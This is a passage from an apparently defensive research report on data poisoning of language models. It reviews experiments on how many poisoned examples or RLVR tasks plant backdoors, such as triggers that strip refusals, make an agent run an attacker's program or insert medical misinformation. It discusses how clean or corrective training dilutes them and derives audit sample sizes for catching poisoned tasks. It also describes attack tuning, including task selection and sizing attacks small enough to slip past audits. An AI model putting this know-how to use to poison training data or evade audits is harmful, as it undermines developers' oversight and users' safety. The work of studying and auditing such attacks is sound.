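The way poisoned examples were spread across batches may still have affected the Llama fine-tuning experiment, which used batches of 32. If 30 poisoned examples are shuffled into a training set with 1,000 ordinary ones, they land in about 20 different batches on average. With 100,000 ordinary examples, nearly every poisoned example is the only one in its batch. Adding clean data therefore spread the poison over more updates, which may have helped the attacker slightly and hidden a small amount of dilution.

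The learning rate had a larger effect. In the GPT-3.5 experiments with 1,000 training examples, Souly and colleagues lowered the service's learning-rate multiplier from 16 to 1, and the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90. Llama also needed more poison at lower learning rates. This supports the idea that the total size of the poisoned updates matters, although the simple formula predicts a sixteenfold increase and the actual increase was 4.5-fold. If a developer uses a lower learning rate for a larger training set, the required poison count could also rise for reasons unrelated to dilution.

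### Clean training before and after the poison

Clean data weakens a backdoor much more when no further poison follows. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on all the poisoned examples first and ordinary data afterwards. The backdoor faded even though none of the ordinary examples contained the trigger. After 100,000 of them, the backdoor's success rate was close to zero, however many poisoned examples the model had seen.

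Poison at the end of fine-tuning worked well with at least 100 examples, but 20 were not enough. At the beginning, 20 had been enough to plant the backdoor, before clean data wore it away. The earlier clean fine-tuning must therefore have made the backdoor harder to plant, and 10,000 clean examples made it harder than 1,000 did. Souly and colleagues say they have no good explanation. They saw nothing similar in Pythia, which learned the backdoor equally fast starting from early and late checkpoints when the learning rate was the same.

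In a real attack the poison would probably be scattered through the data, which was also the most effective arrangement for Llama. Each poisoned example can then restore some of the backdoor that clean data has weakened since the last one. But the gaps between a fixed number of poisoned examples grow with the training set. Thirty poisoned examples are about 33 examples apart in a set of 1,000 and 3,300 apart in a set of 100,000. In a set of 10 million they would be more than 300,000 apart, over three times the amount of clean data that nearly erased Llama's backdoor.

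A constant poison count might therefore fail in a large enough fine-tuning set, although the experiments did not test this. The model may relearn a partly forgotten backdoor faster than it first learned it.

Forgetting was slower in pretraining. After planting the backdoor in Pythia, Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text for at least 1,700 batches, or about 3.6 billion tokens, and the attack's success rate fell gradually. How fast it fell depended on how they had mixed in the poison, but they could not find a pattern with only three mixtures. In another run, five wholly poisoned batches near the end of pretraining produced a backdoor that faded roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean batches. The model also soon stopped reacting to phrases that merely resembled the trigger. That would help an attacker, because a more precise backdoor is harder to discover by accident.

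### Clean data that opposes the behaviour

Examples that directly contradict the planted behaviour dilute a backdoor far more than unrelated ones do. Souly and colleagues simulated alignment training, in which a developer teaches a model to behave well, by fine-tuning their poisoned models on German questions with English answers. These examples did not contain the trigger, but they taught the models not to write German.

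About 100 corrective examples reduced the backdoor's success rate to below 30% in two GPT-3.5 models that had learned the backdoor from 90 and 180 poisoned examples among 10,000. For Pythia, 2,000 corrective examples brought the rate almost to zero, whether or not the model had first gone through ordinary instruction training on 52,000 examples.

Some of this effect may come from training on the corrective examples last. Souly and colleagues also knew exactly which behaviour to correct. A developer unaware of the backdoor has no reason to train the model on German questions with English answers. Defenders are better placed against a backdoor that makes the model comply with harmful requests, because ordinary safety training already trains the model against that behaviour.

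The Llama experiment did not test how much this helps, because it never had more refusals than poisoned examples. A developer's real safety data might contain thousands of refusals for every poisoned example.

Extra refusals could weaken the backdoor by making the model refuse more firmly. They could also strengthen it by teaching the model to tell triggered requests from ordinary ones, much as clean conversations made Pallakonda and colleagues' agents better at waiting for the trigger. Testing this would require keeping 50 poisoned examples fixed while increasing the refusals from 50 to, say, 50,000.

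### False facts without a trigger

Some poison has no trigger and directly contradicts clean data. An attacker might plant articles that make a false claim about a medicine, but the model also learns from accurate articles about it, and a larger training set would usually contain more of those accurate articles. The poison's effect may then depend on its share of the text on that subject.

In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) proposed a general limit on how much poisoning a defence can withstand. Suppose the most data-efficient learner possible needs *n* clean examples to get a particular prediction right. They conjectured that, with a training set of *N* examples, no defence can guarantee that prediction against more than *N*/*n* poisoned ones, up to a constant factor.

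If a fact appears in one of every 10,000 documents, a learner has to read roughly 10,000 documents to come across it, so *n* is about 10,000. A learner trained on a million documents could then tolerate at most around 100 poisoned ones, about as many as there are clean documents containing the fact. In a training set ten times larger, both numbers would be ten times higher. This is a simplified reading of the conjecture, but it shows how the poison's share of the relevant data could matter even when its share of the whole dataset is tiny.

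The conjecture is consistent with backdoors that need a constant number of poisoned examples, because it puts an upper limit on how much poison the best possible defence could withstand, and ordinary training may fail with much less. It is also unproven in general. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) notes rigorous proofs for two special cases, and argues that the conjecture may overestimate attacks that aim to reduce overall accuracy, because one set of poison may not be able to affect many different test inputs at once.

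In the best-known experiment on false facts, Alber, Yang and colleagues (*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, 2025) planted medical misinformation in a popular training dataset. According to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, misinformation making up 0.001% of the training data increased harmful completions by 4.8%, while scores on standard language benchmarks stayed the same.

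The 0.001% is a share of all the training data, most of which has nothing to do with medicine. If text about a subject made up 0.01% of the data, that much misinformation would equal a tenth of it. The amount of competing text varies by subject. According to the medical study's supplement, terms related to depression, strokes and blood pressure are among the most frequent medical concepts in the dataset, The Pile, while the names of specific medicines are among the rarest. The same number of false articles could therefore be a large share of the text about an obscure drug but a negligible share of the text about blood pressure.

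The study shows that a small amount of false text can do measurable harm without a trigger. But we can't tell from the 0.001% result whether the harm came from the number of false articles or from their share of the medical text. An experiment could separate the two by keeping the number of false articles fixed and adding clean data, in some runs about the same subjects and in others about something else.

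### Complex behaviour that has to survive later training

The gibberish backdoor only had to work at the end of pretraining. Hu and colleagues set a harder test, in which an agent had to run the attacker's program after three further stages of clean training. The stages were supervised fine-tuning on about 144,000 examples, direct preference optimization (DPO) on about 9,400 pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning with GRPO on 200 command-line tasks.

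The table gives the percentage of test prompts on which the agent ran the program at least once in 32 attempts. The ordinary trigger is text that could appear naturally in a user's request, and the rare trigger is a string that almost never occurs in normal text. The first six rows are averages over three training runs, and the others come from single runs.

| Model | Trigger | Pretraining tokens | Poisoned documents | After fine-tuning | After DPO | After GRPO |
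|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Ordinary | 100 billion | about 500,000 | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
| 1.7B | Ordinary | 100 billion | about 500,000 | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% |
| 4B | Ordinary | 100 billion | about 500,000 | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| 0.6B | Rare | 100 billion | about 500,000 | 3.1% | 3.9% | 2.1% |
| 1.7B | Rare | 100 billion | about 500,000 | 6.8% | 6.9% | 4.0% |
| 4B | Rare | 100 billion | about 500,000 | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |
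| 4B | Rare | 100 billion | 50,000 | 0.8% | 1.1% | 0.8% |
| 4B | Rare | 100 billion | 2,500 | 0.6% | 0.3% | 1.4% |
| 1.7B | Rare | 40 billion | 50,000 | 30.1% | 29.4% | 20.8% |
| 0.6B | Rare | 15 billion | 50,000 | 1.5% | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| 0.6B | Rare | 15 billion | 2,500 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| 1.7B | Ordinary | 40 billion | 2,500 | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.6B | Ordinary | 15 billion | 2,500 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

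The later stages changed little once fine-tuning had taught the model to act as an agent. This fits the hypothesis, because the clean training did not specifically oppose the planted behaviour. But 200 tasks are a limited test of reinforcement learning, since a commercial developer would use far more.

Hu and colleagues also tried 250 documents with models of all three sizes, and none of those agents ran the program. Their documents average only about 200 tokens, against 1,680 for Souly and colleagues, so 2,500 of them is a fairer comparison with the 250 that produced gibberish. With 2,500, the highest success rate after GRPO was 1.4% of prompts, or 0.07% of individual attempts. An attacker who can try thousands of times could still use such a backdoor, but it is far less reliable than the gibberish attack.

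The low-dose runs also raise some doubt about whether the count is constant. With 50,000 poisoned documents, the 1.7-billion-parameter model reached a success rate of 20.8% after training on 40 billion tokens, while the 4-billion-parameter model reached only 0.8% after 100 billion. Larger models are usually easier to poison, so the additional clean data might have diluted the poison. But chance could explain the difference. In the three runs of the largest model with half a million poisoned documents and the rare trigger, the final success rate ranged from 3.8% to 20.0%, so one run at each low dose is weak evidence.

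The content of the poisoned documents mattered at least as much as their number. When the documents were designed differently, the largest model's success with the ordinary trigger fell from 92.7% to 3.2% at the same poisoning rate. A better design might therefore work with far fewer documents than Hu and colleagues needed. Their results do not establish a minimum, but they also do not support using 250 documents as the figure for complex behaviour that must survive later training.

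### Beyond 260 billion tokens

The largest training set in Souly and colleagues' experiments had 260 billion tokens. Dolma, a public research dataset, has three trillion, more than 11 times as many. For a set of 26 trillion tokens, 100 times the largest tested, we have to extrapolate. The gibberish attack would still take 250 poisoned documents if the required count stayed constant beyond 260 billion tokens, about 800 if it grew with the fourth root of the data, and 25,000 if it grew in proportion to the data.

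The experiments give some reason to expect slow growth, but less reason if a developer adds much more text without enlarging the model. Hu and colleagues add that many developers now finish pretraining with a phase weighted toward high-quality text, and that nobody knows how well poison would survive it.

The other uncertainty is whether a model would forget the backdoor between poisoned documents. In the 13-billion-parameter runs with 250 poisoned documents, the documents were about a billion tokens apart on average, and the model still learned the backdoor. In a training set of 26 trillion tokens, they would be about 100 billion tokens apart. That is as much text as Hu and colleagues used to pretrain an entire model, and about 28 times the 3.6 billion tokens over which Souly and colleagues saw Pythia's backdoor begin to fade.

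## How many poisoned tasks reinforcement learning needs

Researchers have studied poisoning in reinforcement learning far less than in pretraining and fine-tuning. The most direct evidence comes from Guo and colleagues, who added 200 poisoned tasks to each of three RLVR training sets. One set had about 8,000 mathematics problems, another about 10,000 programming problems and the third about 13,000 science questions, so the poisoned share ranged from 1.5% to 2.4%. They trained five models with 3 billion to 14 billion parameters on each set.

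The backdoor makes a model comply with harmful requests. The verifier still checks only the answer to an ordinary problem, but the attacker writes the prompts so that a model that refuses loses the reward. Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, had an attack success rate of 15.6% after training on clean mathematics tasks and 67.1% after training with the 200 poisoned tasks mixed in. Across all 15 combinations of model and subject, the average rose from 15% to 69%. Without the trigger, the poisoned models' safety scores stayed within 0.6 points of the cleanly trained models' scores.

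These rates somewhat overstate how often the attack works on a single attempt, because a request counted as a success if at least one of eight attempts produced a harmful answer. Guo and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-7B's average score for harmful behaviour rose from 0.05 to 0.35, so a single attempt with the trigger probably failed more often than it succeeded.

The trigger is a long set of instructions that works as a weak jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to drop its refusals) even without poisoning. On one benchmark, adding it to harmful requests raised the unpoisoned model's rate from 2% to 18%. After poisoned training, the rate was 59%. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that such a long trigger is easier to detect than the short phrases that work in supervised fine-tuning. They also say their method is limited to backdoors that remove a model's refusals.

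Guo and colleagues chose the 200 tasks by trying candidates on other open models and keeping the most effective, so the tasks were not typical of an attacker's first attempt. When they skipped one of their two selection steps, success on three benchmarks fell from 59%, 65% and 72% to 43%, 48% and 54%. When they skipped the other, it fell to 9%, 33% and 26%, not far above the unpoisoned model's 2%, 23% and 17%. An attacker who could not test the tasks beforehand might need many more than 200, or might fail.

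### Does the size of the training set matter?

Guo and colleagues write that the backdoor requires only 200 poisoned tasks "regardless of the dataset size". Their main results partly test this claim, because they also trained every model on the poisoned tasks alone. The first figure in each pair in the table is the attack success rate after training on only the 200 poisoned tasks, and the second is the rate after training on the same tasks mixed with clean ones.

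| Model | Mathematics, 8,000 clean tasks | Programming, 10,000 clean tasks | Science, 13,000 clean tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 73.5% / 74.4% | 72.8% / 74.9% | 70.2% / 71.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.5% / 67.1% | 61.7% / 64.3% | 60.2% / 61.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 60.5% / 64.3% | 59.4% / 62.8% | 58.9% / 60.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 71.3% / 73.2% | 67.5% / 68.0% | 66.8% / 67.1% |
| Llama3-8B | 74.0% / 75.7% | 76.9% / 76.3% | 71.9% / 72.9% |

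For all five models, the attack was least successful in the science set, which is also the largest. The difference probably comes from the tasks themselves rather than from dilution, because the science poison was also the least effective when there were no clean tasks at all.

Within each subject, adding the clean tasks made the training set 41 to 66 times larger. The success rate rose slightly in 14 of the 15 cases and fell by 0.6 points in the other. If a backdoor needed a fixed fraction of the data, diluting the poison this much should have weakened it severely. The results are therefore good evidence that a backdoor does not need a fixed fraction, at least for training sets of up to about 13,000 tasks.

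These experiments are weaker evidence for a constant count because they show that 200 tasks are enough, but not that fewer would fail. If 50 would have been enough without any clean data, the number needed could have grown fourfold before 200 stopped working. Growth with the cube root of the training-set size would multiply that number by only 3.4 to 4 over this range. Carlini and Terzis's 75 poisoned pairs also seemed unaffected by clean data until the training set became large enough.

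In a separate test, Guo and colleagues mixed poisoned tasks with different amounts of clean data and found that the attack's success rate stayed much the same as long as the number of poisoned tasks did. They present the results as a heatmap and don't state the dataset sizes or success rates in the text. The largest dataset they describe has 13,000 tasks, so this test presumably doesn't extend the range of dataset sizes by much.

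In a larger training set, the same number of poisoned tasks would also appear less often during training. Guo and colleagues used a batch size of 256. If that figure counts tasks, the average batch in their mixed runs contained between four and six poisoned tasks, and nearly every update included some. If 200 tasks in a set of a million were poisoned, one would appear about every 20 batches on average. The backdoor would then have to persist through long stretches of clean training, which Guo and colleagues did not test.

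Guo and colleagues attribute the constant number of poisoned tasks to reinforcement learning's resistance to forgetting, but they did not measure how quickly training on clean tasks erases the backdoor. The backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted in pretraining survived reinforcement learning on 200 clean tasks, but the gaps between poisoned tasks in a set of a million are far longer than that.

With the same 200 tasks, success was lower in the larger Qwen models in every subject, the opposite of the effect of size in most supervised experiments. These results give no reason to expect larger models to make up for dilution in RLVR, as they may in pretraining. A reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters was the most susceptible, with success rising from 22.5% to 84% after poisoned mathematics training. However, the models had different safety training, so size may not be the cause.

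There seems to be no published replication of the study. Other recent work on backdoors and reinforcement learning mostly assumes the attacker controls the training. *MirageBackdoor* (2026) makes a model reason correctly but give a wrong answer, and *ReShift* (2026) makes a model that handles images and text abandon a correct line of reasoning. In both cases the attacker trains the model and then releases it, so a developer can't use either result to estimate how many poisoned tasks an outside supplier would have to plant.

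### What one poisoned task contributes

Guo and colleagues planted 200 poisoned tasks in the mathematics run. Each task had eight rollouts in each of five passes, so 8,000 of the run's roughly 328,000 rollouts were poisoned.

Supervised fine-tuning was more efficient, as about 50 poisoned examples matched the effect of 200 poisoned RLVR tasks. For Qwen2.5-3B, the success rate was 67.4% with 50 supervised examples and 68.9% with 200 RLVR tasks. Five passes over the 50 examples exposed the model to the poison 250 times. Reinforcement learning used four times as many poisoned items and 32 times as many exposures.

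The four-to-one ratio is not a general conversion rate. The supervised runs used a learning rate 200 times higher and LoRA, which usually calls for higher rates. The comparison also does not test dilution, because Guo and colleagues used only poisoned data to make the methods easier to compare.

The result also depends on which behaviour the attacker wants. On harmful agent and coding tasks unlike those in training, the model trained on 200 supervised examples had a success rate of 38.9%, compared with 81.9% for the model trained on 200 RLVR tasks and 21.7% for the original model. Fifty supervised examples may be enough to make a model comply with familiar kinds of harmful request, but even 200 had much less effect on unfamiliar ones.

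Like a clean task, a poisoned one has no effect under GRPO when all its rollouts score alike. If a task has *G* rollouts and a share *q* of them pass, the absolute sizes of the advantages add up to

2*G* × √( *q*(1 − *q*) ).

This total is greatest when half the rollouts pass. With one pass in eight, it is already about two-thirds of the maximum.

Suppose the model earns the reward whenever it complies, and it initially complies in 2% of attempts. The chance that it refuses in all eight rollouts is 0.98⁸, or about 85%, so only about 30 of the 200 poisoned tasks would have any effect in the first pass. If the model initially complied in 10% of attempts, about 114 would. With 64 rollouts per task, the number used in *DeepSeekMath*, about 145 would have an effect even at a 2% rate.

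A developer could therefore receive 200 poisoned tasks, of which far fewer affect training. Stronger safety training should reduce that number further, and larger groups of rollouts should increase it. This may be why task selection mattered so much. Guo and colleagues found that models with safety training still occasionally produce harmful answers if they make enough attempts, and reinforcement learning can amplify those rare answers.

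The signal also weakens once an attack succeeds, because nearly all the rollouts then earn the reward. Guo and colleagues saw harmful behaviour gradually increase during training while the spread of rewards on the poisoned tasks narrowed. If clean training later weakened the backdoor, some rollouts would fail again, and further training on the poisoned tasks could restore it.

That condition may not hold in a large training set. The model in these experiments went through the set five times, so adding clean tasks did not change the number of poisoned rollouts. A developer with a fixed computing budget might make fewer passes over a larger set. The 328,000 rollouts of the mathematics run would cover 41,000 tasks once, and 200 poisoned tasks among them would produce 1,600 rollouts instead of 8,000. With 410,000 tasks, the same number of rollouts would cover only a tenth of them, including about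 20 of the 200 poisoned ones.

For a fixed number of rollouts, the model's exposure to poison depends on the poison fraction, even if the number of exposures needed to plant a backdoor is constant. Developers who buy more tasks will often spend more on training too, in which case exposure falls more slowly or not at all. The claim of a constant poison count in RLVR makes sense only if the number of passes and the number of rollouts per task stay roughly the same.

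### Poisoned tasks and poisoned rollouts

The share of poison matters differently when an attacker can submit rollouts directly. *Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) studies decentralised GRPO, in which several participants generate answers and each trains on the combined collection. A malicious participant can contribute answers that pass the verifier but contain unwanted content. GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, so training reinforces the unwanted content along with the correct solution.

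When a quarter of the participation was malicious, the attacks made honest participants' models insert a fixed phrase into nearly all their answers within 40 training steps. Other attacks made models get a particular sum wrong about 90% of the time, add a potentially malicious code library to just over half of their programs, or write answers more than twice as long as usual. Each step used 32 tasks with 12 answers each, so a quarter of the answers over 40 steps is 3,840. Most of these attacks had no trigger, unlike backdoors, and the attacker did not have to wait for the model to produce the behaviour itself.

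Blagoev and colleagues compared two ways of dividing the work. In one, every participant supplies some of the answers to each task. Attacks on this setup failed when malicious participation was very low, because too few of the answers to each task were poisoned. In the other, each participant supplies all the answers to its own tasks, and the attacks' success hardly fell as malicious participation decreased. The two tests used different attacks, so the division of work may not explain the whole difference.

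A poisoned task in an ordinary training set resembles the second arrangement, because all its rollouts come from the same poisoned prompt. Clean tasks do not change which of those rollouts count as successful, or by how much. They can weaken the backdoor only by changing the parameters later or by leaving less training time for the poisoned tasks.

This gives a plausible reason why adding clean tasks had so little effect in the experiments by Guo and colleagues. It does not establish that the number of poisoned tasks needed stays constant for large training sets. Blagoev and colleagues mainly studied the ratio of malicious participation and did not hold the number of poisoned tasks fixed while adding clean data.

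### Learned reward models

Before RLVR became common, much of the work on poisoning concerned reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which they prefer, and the language model trains on the reward model's scores. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, planted a backdoor by tampering with this feedback. The reward model then favoured harmful answers when the trigger was present, and the language model learned to produce them.

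Guo and colleagues used this method when they compared three ways of training. They poisoned 5% of a sample of safety conversations by reversing which answer counted as better, trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on the result, and then trained the target model on the same prompts. Attacks on RLHF had the lowest success rates of the three. The attacker has to influence the reward model first and then rely on it to give the language model a strong enough signal.

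There is a further reason to think that the poison fraction might matter more here. A reward model commonly learns from pairs of answers through

*P*(answer *a* preferred to answer *b*) = 1 / (1 + exp( −(*R*(*a*) − *R*(*b*)) )),

where *R* is the score that the model assigns. Suppose the pairs always contrast a harmful answer with a refusal, and a fraction *p* of them have reversed labels. If the reward model ignores the trigger, the best-fitting difference in score between the harmful answer and the refusal is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). With 5% of the labels reversed, this is about −2.9, and the model still clearly favours the refusal. More clean comparisons would make the difference more negative.

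If the reward model separates triggered prompts perfectly from ordinary ones, it can learn the opposite preference for the triggered prompts without interference from the clean comparisons. A real reward model probably separates them only partly. Clean labels could then dilute the poison by training the model toward the opposite preference on very similar prompts, as the corrective examples did in Souly and colleagues' experiments. None of the RLHF experiments described here tested this by adding clean comparisons to a fixed number of poisoned ones.

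A fixed verifier removes that source of dilution, because clean tasks cannot change how it scores a poisoned one. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) calls GRPO essentially robust to poisoned preference data because it trains without external preference labels. That is true when GRPO uses a rule-based reward, but not when it uses a learned reward model, as in *DeepSeekMath*. The claim also doesn't cover attacks like the one Guo and colleagues used, in which the attacker supplies tasks instead of labels.

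### Backdoors in game and robot agents

Research on backdoors in reinforcement learning started with agents that play games or control robots. The usual attack makes the agent take an action the attacker chose, such as turning or stopping, when the trigger appears in its observations. One of the best-known attacks, TrojDRL, adds triggers to some training observations and alters the corresponding rewards. SleeperNets instead alters completed records of the agent's behaviour before the agent learns from them.

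Studies in this field generally measure the attacker's budget as a fraction of training steps or states. In *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, for example, Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026) set the number of poisoned steps by the formula

*K* = ⌊β*H*⌋,

where *H* is the number of recorded steps, β is the poisoning ratio and the brackets mean rounding down. With their ratio of 5%, a recording of 10,000 steps contains 500 poisoned ones and a recording of 100,000 contains 5,000. The amount of poison grows with the data by definition, so the experiment cannot show whether 500 poisoned steps would still have been enough in the longer recording.

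Huang and colleagues gave four attacks the same 5% budget and tested the resulting agents on a small wheeled robot. SleeperNets caused the chosen behaviour in 21.3% of trials, TrojDRL in 34.5%, and BadRL, which concentrates the poison on the most influential moments, in 57.0%. Their own attack reached 83.5%, but they designed it for robots whose other sensors the attacker cannot control, so the comparison favours it. Even so, the fourfold difference at the same budget shows that a poison fraction predicts little without details of the attack. The effect of task choice in RLVR showed the same thing.

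These studies have only limited bearing on language models trained with RLVR, because a simulator can generate new steps for as long as training continues, whereas a developer usually has a finite list of tasks. A malicious simulator can keep adding triggers throughout training, so its designer has little reason to care about their total number and is mainly concerned with keeping them rare enough to escape notice.

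### Poisoned environments

The closest experiment to a poisoned training environment is an attack named Daze, described in *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026). The attacker develops the simulator in which someone else trains an agent. The simulator changes some observations and the consequences of some actions, but the attacker cannot see or change the rewards. Rathbun and colleagues planted backdoors in agents for simulated robots and video games, and transferred the attack to real robots. In one demonstration, the trigger made a robot accelerate at a junction and crash.

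Daze is relevant to audits because the attack worked even though the reward was calculated honestly. A reviewer who read only the prompt and the verifier could miss the same kind of manipulation in a language model's training environment. But Rathbun and colleagues measured the amount of poisoning as the proportion of states in which the trigger appears, and their attacker controlled the entire simulator. The experiment therefore does not show what happens when one poisoned environment is among hundreds of clean ones.

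No published study appears to have varied the number of clean environments while keeping the number of poisoned ones fixed. Guo and colleagues counted tasks rather than environments and planted the poison in the prompts, so their experiments do not fill this gap. There is also no evidence on whether 200 poisoned tasks in a single environment would be as effective as the same number spread over 200 environments.

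Putting all the poisoned tasks in one environment could help the attacker by giving the model many consistent examples of the trigger, but the model might then learn to misbehave only when it recognised that environment. Spreading the same tasks over many environments would make the model less likely to tie the behaviour to one setting, but the attacker would need access to more suppliers or more of one supplier's products. An experiment could compare the two approaches by planting 200 poisoned tasks in one environment in some runs and across 200 environments in others, then increasing the number of clean environments.

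## The chance that a random sample contains a poisoned task

An auditor can use a poison count, such as the 200 tasks that Guo and colleagues used, to work out how many randomly chosen tasks to review for a good chance of finding at least one poisoned task. We assume for now that reviewers recognise every poisoned task they read, so the audit fails only if the sample contains none.

### From the miss probability to the audit share

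Write C(*a*, *b*) for the number of different ways to choose *b* items from *a*. An auditor who reviews *m* of the *N* tasks could draw C(*N*, *m*) different samples, all equally likely. If *K* of the tasks are poisoned, C(*N* − *K*, *m*) of those samples consist entirely of clean tasks. The probability of missing all the poison is therefore

*P*(miss) = C(*N* − *K*, *m*) / C(*N*, *m*).

Suppose there are ten tasks, two of them poisoned, and the auditor reviews three at random. Of the 120 possible samples, 56 contain no poisoned task, so the auditor misses both 47% of the time.

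The same probability is easier to work with if we follow the poisoned tasks instead of the sample. The first poisoned task falls outside the sample with probability (*N* − *m*)/*N*, which is 1 − *f*, where *f* is the audit share. If it does, *N* − 1 tasks remain and *N* − *m* − 1 of them are outside the sample, so the second escapes with probability (*N* − *m* − 1)/(*N* − 1). Continuing to the last poisoned task gives

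*P*(miss) = (*N* − *m*)/*N* × (*N* − *m* − 1)/(*N* − 1) × … × (*N* − *m* − *K* + 1)/(*N* − *K* + 1).

In the example with ten tasks this is 7/10 × 6/9, which is again 47%. Each factor is slightly smaller than the one before, because every poisoned task that escapes takes up one of the unread places. Treating all the factors as equal to the first gives a simple approximation that is never too low:

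*P*(miss) ≈ (1 − *f*)^*K*.

For the ten tasks, the approximation gives 49%. In a training set of realistic size, the approximate and exact values are almost the same. If 100 of 20,000 tasks are poisoned and 600 are reviewed, the exact miss probability is 4.72% and the approximation gives 4.76%.

To find the share that keeps the miss probability down to δ, set (1 − *f*)^*K* equal to δ and solve for *f*:

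*f* = 1 − δ^(1/*K*).

An audit that samples a share *f* of the tasks leaves out each poisoned task with a probability of about 1 − *f*, whatever the size of the training set. It misses the poison only if it leaves out all *K* poisoned tasks. The auditor can therefore choose *f* knowing only *K* and the acceptable risk of missing the poison.

Aslam, Popa and Rivest (2007) derived the same formula for election audits in *On Estimating the Size and Confidence of a Statistical Audit*. They proved that the sample size it gives is never too small and, before rounding, exceeds the minimum by at most ln(1/δ) items. At 95% confidence, this limit is about three unnecessary reviews, whatever the size of the training set.

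The table gives the share for several poison counts. The last two columns refer to the 95% audit.

| Poison count *K* | Share for 90% detection | Share for 95% detection | Share for 99% detection | Reviews in a set of 20,000 | Average number of poisoned tasks in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.6% | 25.9% | 36.9% | 5,178 | 2.6 |
| 50 | 4.5% | 5.8% | 8.8% | 1,164 | 2.9 |
| 200 | 1.1% | 1.5% | 2.3% | 298 | 3.0 |
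| 250 | 0.9% | 1.2% | 1.8% | 239 | 3.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 60 | 3.0 |

For Guo and colleagues' mathematics set, with its 8,000 clean tasks and 200 poisoned ones, a 95% audit would take about 122 reviews.

### Why the sample contains about three poisoned tasks

The average number of poisoned tasks in the sample is *f* × *K*. When *K* is large, δ^(1/*K*) is very close to 1 − ln(1/δ)/*K*, so

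*f* × *K* ≈ ln(1/δ).

For 95% detection, δ is 0.05 and the average is ln 20, or about 3. For 99% detection, the average is ln 100, or about 4.6.

Finding one poisoned task would be enough to alert an auditor, but the number in a random sample varies. If samples contain three poisoned tasks on average, about 5% contain none, 15% contain one, 22% contain two and 58% contain three or more. An auditor who aimed for an average of one would find none about 37% of the time.

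This gives a quick rule for 95% detection: the auditor reviews a share of 3/*K* of the tasks. For 200 poisoned tasks, that is 1.5%, which matches the table. For ten, it is 30%, somewhat more than the 25.9% an auditor needs. The rule is exact only if the auditor can draw the same task twice, and repeat draws waste some reviews when the sample is a large share of the tasks.

### Choosing the design count

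The hard part is choosing *K*. Published counts range from about ten to about 1,000, including Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. As *K* rises across that range, the share of tasks needed for 95% detection falls nearly a hundredfold, from 25.9% to 0.3%. Moving from 90% to 99% detection only doubles the share.

An auditor who sizes the sample for a design count *D* will face some other number of poisoned tasks, *K*. The miss probability is then

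*P*(miss) ≈ δ^(*K*/*D*).

Suppose an audit is sized to have a 95% chance of sampling at least one poisoned task if the attacker plants 250. That chance rises to 99.75% if the attacker plants 500, but falls to 45% if the attacker needs and plants only 50, and to 11% if ten are enough. An auditor who overestimates how many poisoned tasks the attacker will plant may therefore run an audit that probably finds none of them, while underestimating the number leads to extra reviews.

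Attackers don't know exactly how much poison will work either. Near the threshold, the random seed alone can determine whether the attack works, as it did in Pallakonda and colleagues' experiments. A cautious attacker would therefore add more poisoned tasks than seem necessary, but every poisoned task gives the auditor another chance to find the poison, even if that task has no effect on training.

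An audit might therefore push attackers who know about it towards smaller attacks, which are less reliable but more likely to get past the reviewers. With an audit share of 1.5%, an attacker who plants 200 tasks escapes about 5% of the time, and one who plants 100 escapes about 22% of the time. If 100 tasks are at least a quarter as likely as 200 to install the backdoor, the smaller attack is more likely to succeed overall. So the number of tasks that makes an attack reliable is probably too high to use when designing the audit.

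For RLVR, 200 poisoned tasks is also only a number that worked, and fewer might be enough. A developer who wants a safety margin might size the audit for 50, which raises the share to review from 1.5% to 5.8%, because the number of reviews needed is roughly inversely proportional to the number of poisoned tasks assumed. If one poisoned task were enough, as Peinemann and colleagues proved for some simple models, the auditor would have to read 95% of the training set.

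An auditor with a fixed budget can turn the calculation around and ask what the smallest detectable attack is:

*K* = ln δ / ln(1 − *f*).

A random sample of 600 tasks out of 20,000 has at least a 95% chance of containing a poisoned task if 99 or more of the 20,000 are poisoned. A 1% sample has the same chance if 299 or more are poisoned. Its chance falls to 87% if 200 are poisoned and 39% if 50 are.

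The 95% is the chance that an audit of this size would find an attack at least as large as the design count. It is not the probability that the training set is clean when the audit finds nothing, because that also depends on how likely an attack was in the first place. A clean sample also can't rule out a handful of poisoned tasks. The auditor would have to review every task to do that.

### Poison concentrated in one environment

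The calculation works only if the auditor draws individual tasks. Suppose a training set consists of 1,000 environments with the same number of tasks in each, and all 250 poisoned tasks are in one of them. If the auditor picks 50 environments at random and reads every task in them, reviewers have fewer unfamiliar settings to learn, but the chance of including the poisoned environment is only 5%. The poisoned tasks are all drawn or missed together, so they effectively count as one. If the auditor instead draws 5% of the tasks at random from the full list, which is the same number of reviews, the chance of missing all 250 is 0.95^250, or less than one in 300,000.

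### Nuclear safeguards

Nuclear inspectors have used this calculation for a similar purpose. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that countries do not secretly divert nuclear material to weapons. Its safeguards glossary defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive device, allowing for losses during manufacture. For plutonium this is 8 kilograms. That amount does not depend on how much plutonium a facility holds, just as a constant poison count does not depend on how many clean tasks the dataset contains.

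The inspectors divide a facility's stock into groups of similar items, such as fuel assemblies, and check a random sample from each group. The IAEA gives the sample size as

*n* = *N* × (1 − β^(1/*D*)), rounded up,

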